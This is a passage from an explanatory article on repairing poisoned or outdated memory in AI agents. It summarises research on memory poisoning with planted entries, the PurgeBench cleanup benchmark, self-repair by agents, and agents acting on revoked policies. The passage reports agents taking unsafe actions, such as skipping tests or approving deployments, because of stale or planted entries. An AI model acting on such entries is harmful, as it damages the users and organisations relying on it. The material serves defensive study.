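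Even so, most of the affected items were never restored. After deletions, the program restored 22.4% of the items it considered repairable on ToolBench and 5.1% on MemoryArena. After corrections, it restored 45.1% and 33.1%, because it could use the replacement to rebuild them. This is a good reason to correct the flaky-tests entry rather than delete it.

Withdrawing the old release procedure first also makes the repair take about twice as long, but otherwise the agent would keep using it until the new one was ready. The delay is clearly worthwhile if the old procedure skips tests, though a team that needs to release an urgent fix during the repair might have to write the steps by hand.

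The checks on rebuilt items also need to be thorough. The false-pass rate was 88.6% when the program checked only their format, 29.8% when it checked only how they performed on tasks, and zero with the full set of checks. Zhao and colleagues caution that passing their checks doesn't guarantee that an item is right in every future situation. A release procedure that omits integration tests still has the correct format and gets the release out, so a person should probably read a rebuilt item before the agent uses it.

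If a team has also trained a model on its agent's experience, the bad lesson may be in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a small model trained to use tools. Repairing only the stored items stopped the agent from using outdated ones, but the model scored 12.5% on a test of whether the invalid behaviour was gone. Retraining only the model raised that score to 85.7%, but 83.4% of actions still used outdated stored items. When they did both, no actions used outdated items and the score was 86.4%, which isn't complete erasure.

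### When nobody recorded the links

The repair depends on complete records of what came from what. Zhao and colleagues removed a random share of the links in those records to see how quickly the repair broke down.

| Links missing | Affected items still available after repair |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

One missing link does so much damage because the program can't find anything beyond it. If there is no link from the flaky-tests entry to the merge rule, the program leaves both the merge rule and the release procedure in use. The figures are close to what one would get if each affected item depended on about 19 links, all of which had to be present:

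1 − 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 17%, and 1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 62%

Summarising is a likely way to lose the links between an entry and its sources. Suppose the agent condenses 600 notes into the repository overview. If the system records no sources for the overview, the program won't withdraw it when someone deletes the flaky-tests entry. If the system links the overview to all 600 notes as a precaution, correcting any one of them takes the whole overview out of use. Linking each sentence to its sources would be better, but the model that wrote the summary may not identify them correctly.

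*MemTX* (2026), which repairs derived items by type, acknowledges the same limitation and never repairs a derivation that nobody recorded. When records of what was derived from a bad entry are missing, the safest response is to withdraw every summary and procedure the agent wrote after saving that entry. That would remove many good ones, but the team can rebuild them from notes it still trusts.

### Cleaning a store full of planted entries

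So far the repair has started from one known entry. After an attack, a team may know only that the store contains planted text. Munirathinam tested recovery from this with PurgeBench, a benchmark that puts 30 bad entries of five kinds into a store: direct, laundered, entangled, dormant and procedural. Entangled entries are harmful instructions inside an otherwise legitimate memory from a trusted source. Seven procedures then tried to clean the store, and each got a score for recovery completeness (RC):

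RC = harmonic mean(eradication, utility retained) × resistance to re-emergence

Eradication is the share of the bad content that the procedure removed, and utility retained is the share of useful memory it kept. The last term, the re-emergence score, falls if bad content comes back. The harmonic mean of two numbers is twice their product divided by their sum, and is low whenever either number is low. For example, a procedure might remove 24 of the 30 planted entries (0.8), keep 90% of the useful memory and score 0.9 for re-emergence.

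harmonic mean = 2 × 0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 0.85

RC = 0.85 × 0.9 ≈ 0.76

Doing nothing scores zero because eradication is zero, and wiping the whole store scores zero because it keeps nothing useful.

The best procedure removed all entries from untrusted sources and scored 0.64. It got rid of the direct, laundered, dormant and procedural entries but none of the entangled ones. If the five kinds were equally common, a procedure whose only error was missing the entangled entries would score about 0.89. The lower score suggests that the procedure also lost some useful memory or let some bad content return.

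Content detectors from Agent Memory Guard, a tool from the software security organisation OWASP, scored only 0.036, barely better than doing nothing. They look for typical signs of injected commands and leaked secrets, but the planted entries were plausible false statements, so there was little to detect. Munirathinam built both the benchmark and the memory format that did best on it, and acknowledges that this is a self-evaluation.

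The best procedure would remove the flaky-tests entry if the agent copied it from a downloaded package's contributor guide and the system kept that source. If the agent wrote the entry after its own test run, the entry would stay because its source is trusted. The entry is also entangled in a sense, because one sentence contains both a true observation and a bad permission. Munirathinam suggests cutting out the harmful part of such an entry and keeping the rest, but hasn't built this. For now, memorywire's recovery tool sets these entries aside for a person. It can preview its changes, and its deletions are reversible by default.

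### Agents that clean up their own memory

Chen and colleagues, whose MemSecBench results were discussed earlier in connection with audits, had agents clean up their own memory. In each of 310 cases, the agent first encountered bad content during an ordinary task. If the agent saved it, the researchers copied the poisoned memory and asked the agent to repair it. They used the same neutral request every time, without naming the bad entry. A judge model then compared the memory before and after, ignoring the agent's own claims about what it had deleted. The judge agreed with each of two human annotators on about 91% of a 500-item sample.

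Of every 100 poisoned cases, on average across 24 setups:

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Bad content gone, all required good memories kept | 56 |
| Bad content gone, at least one required good memory lost | 30 |
| Good memories kept, bad content still there | 6 |
| Both went wrong | 7 |

Agents lost good memories much more often than they failed to remove bad ones. Anyone who checked only whether the bad content was gone would have counted those 30 cases as successes.

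Repair succeeded in 21 to 93% of cases, depending on the setup. The average was about 70% with the OpenClaw agent and 42% with Hermes. The memory system A-MEM had both the best and the worst results. With GPT-5.5, its repairs succeeded in 93% of cases in OpenClaw and 24% in Hermes. The researchers ran each case only once per setup, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 93% and 24% is far too big to be chance. A team can't assume that repairs that work well with a memory system in one agent will work well with it in another.

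A person who has traced a failure to the flaky-tests entry can give a much more precise instruction than the neutral request in these tests. That should help, though the agent may still delete the sound note about slow machines along with the faulty entry. A reviewer can quickly compare the memory store before and after a repair, and any loss is easy to fix if deletions are reversible.

### Revoked entries that agents still follow

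Reversible deletion has its own risk, because a record that stays in the store can still turn up in a search. Many memory systems mark an outdated fact as invalid but keep it as history. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tests whether that mark stops an agent from acting on the fact. The study covers Graphiti and Zep, which share an engine, as well as Mem0, LangMem and Cognee.

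In each of nine scenarios, the store held a revoked policy that allowed something harmful and a current policy that forbade it. In one, the revoked policy required only one reviewer to approve a deployment. The researchers asked an ordinary question, gave the agent the search results, and recorded whether it chose the safe or the unsafe action. As in most applications, the agent saw the text of each policy but not its date or status. Each of nine models ran every scenario ten times, for a total of 810 trials per system.

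Graphiti returned the revoked policy in every scenario and ranked it above its replacement. Mem0 did the same when an option to include expired records was switched on. With these two systems, agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). All nine models took it, at rates from 15 to 60%, and the stronger models did no better than the cheaper ones. The 43.1% doesn't describe all five systems in normal use, because Mem0 hides expired records by default, and LangMem and Cognee had deleted the old policy.

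Shen and colleagues think the old policies ranked first because their wording was more absolute. The same could easily happen here, since "failures can be ignored" is a firmer answer to a question about a failed test than "cause unknown".

When the search left out records marked as revoked, no agent took the unsafe action in any of the 1,620 trials. Telling the agent to disregard outdated facts reduced the rate of unsafe actions only to 37.2%, because nothing in the text showed which policy was outdated. Checking the chosen action reduced the rate to 18.1%, even though the checker was given the revoked policies.

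But the system has to mark the record first. When the researchers supplied only plain text saying that a policy had changed, Mem0, LangMem and Cognee recorded the revocation in none of the nine scenarios, Graphiti in four and Zep in six. Zep also didn't expose the mark to applications, so they couldn't use it to filter the results. If a developer tells an agent "we don't ignore integration failures any more", the store may therefore contain both the old rule and the new one, with neither marked.

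Shen and colleagues built a guard that checks records as the agent reads them. It withholds records marked as revoked and the older of any two conflicting facts. An early version guessed which fact was older from the order of the search results. With one system, this removed the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0 to 100%. The final version keeps both facts and reports the conflict when it can't tell which is older. With Zep, it caught only 4 of 14 revoked records and cut unsafe actions from 364 to 315 of 810. Reviewing the conflicts that the guard can't resolve is a good use of a reviewer's time at first read, since someone on the project probably knows which rule is current.

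### Going back to an earlier version

If the whole store is restored to an earlier version, no one has to search for derived entries. The restore removes everything the agent wrote there after that version, including the merge rule and the release procedure, whether or not anyone recorded where they came from.

A full restore also discards everything good that the agent has learned since the backup. The finance team reported the duplicate refunds ten days after the release, about 31 days after the agent saved the flaky-tests entry. An agent that saves 200 entries a week would have added nearly 900 by then, about 18 of them bad. A full restore would discard some 870 sound entries to remove those 18. It makes sense when an attacker has filled the store with planted text, but is excessive for one bad note. A restore can also bring back bad entries that earlier audits removed, so the team should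 keep a list of those and delete them again. Ding and colleagues count rollback itself among the new points of attack.

A compromise is to restore the old version and treat the discarded entries as new proposals. Entries with a clear source and no link to the bad one could go back automatically, and a person would check the rest.

Cloudflare's tutorial takes a narrower approach and undoes one approved save at a time. The system records the identifier of each document the agent saves, and a rollback uses it to delete the document. The developer has to write a reversal step for each kind of change. The tutorial's step suits new documents, but undoing a save that replaced an older document would require restoring the old text, so the system would have to keep a copy. The rollback also doesn't change anything the agent wrote elsewhere after reading the document.

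### Effects outside the memory store

None of these methods reverses what the agent has already done with a bad entry. Ding and colleagues argue that outside commitments, such as a partly completed purchase, should at least remain traceable to the stored item that authorised them. Similarly, when someone revokes a belief, *MemTX* looks up the actions that followed from it, calls for a compensating action where the tool allows one, and records the others as irreversible. In its example, revoking a false belief about who is eligible for a refund takes the customer summary built on it out of use and flags any refund the agent has already paid.

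*MemTX* logs each compensating action as an obligation that a person still has to carry out. It also treats each tool as either reversible or not, although a refund that is easy to cancel at first may be impossible to cancel once it has settled.

Those deadlines could help a team decide how often to audit. If a refund takes two days to settle, a daily audit that catches the flaky-tests entry would leave time to cancel some of the duplicate payments. A weekly audit would usually find it too late, and the company would have to ask its customers for the money back. A merged change can be reversed for longer, but each later change that relies on it makes that harder. An email can't be recalled once sent, so if a doubtful entry has led to one, the review has to happen before the agent sends it.
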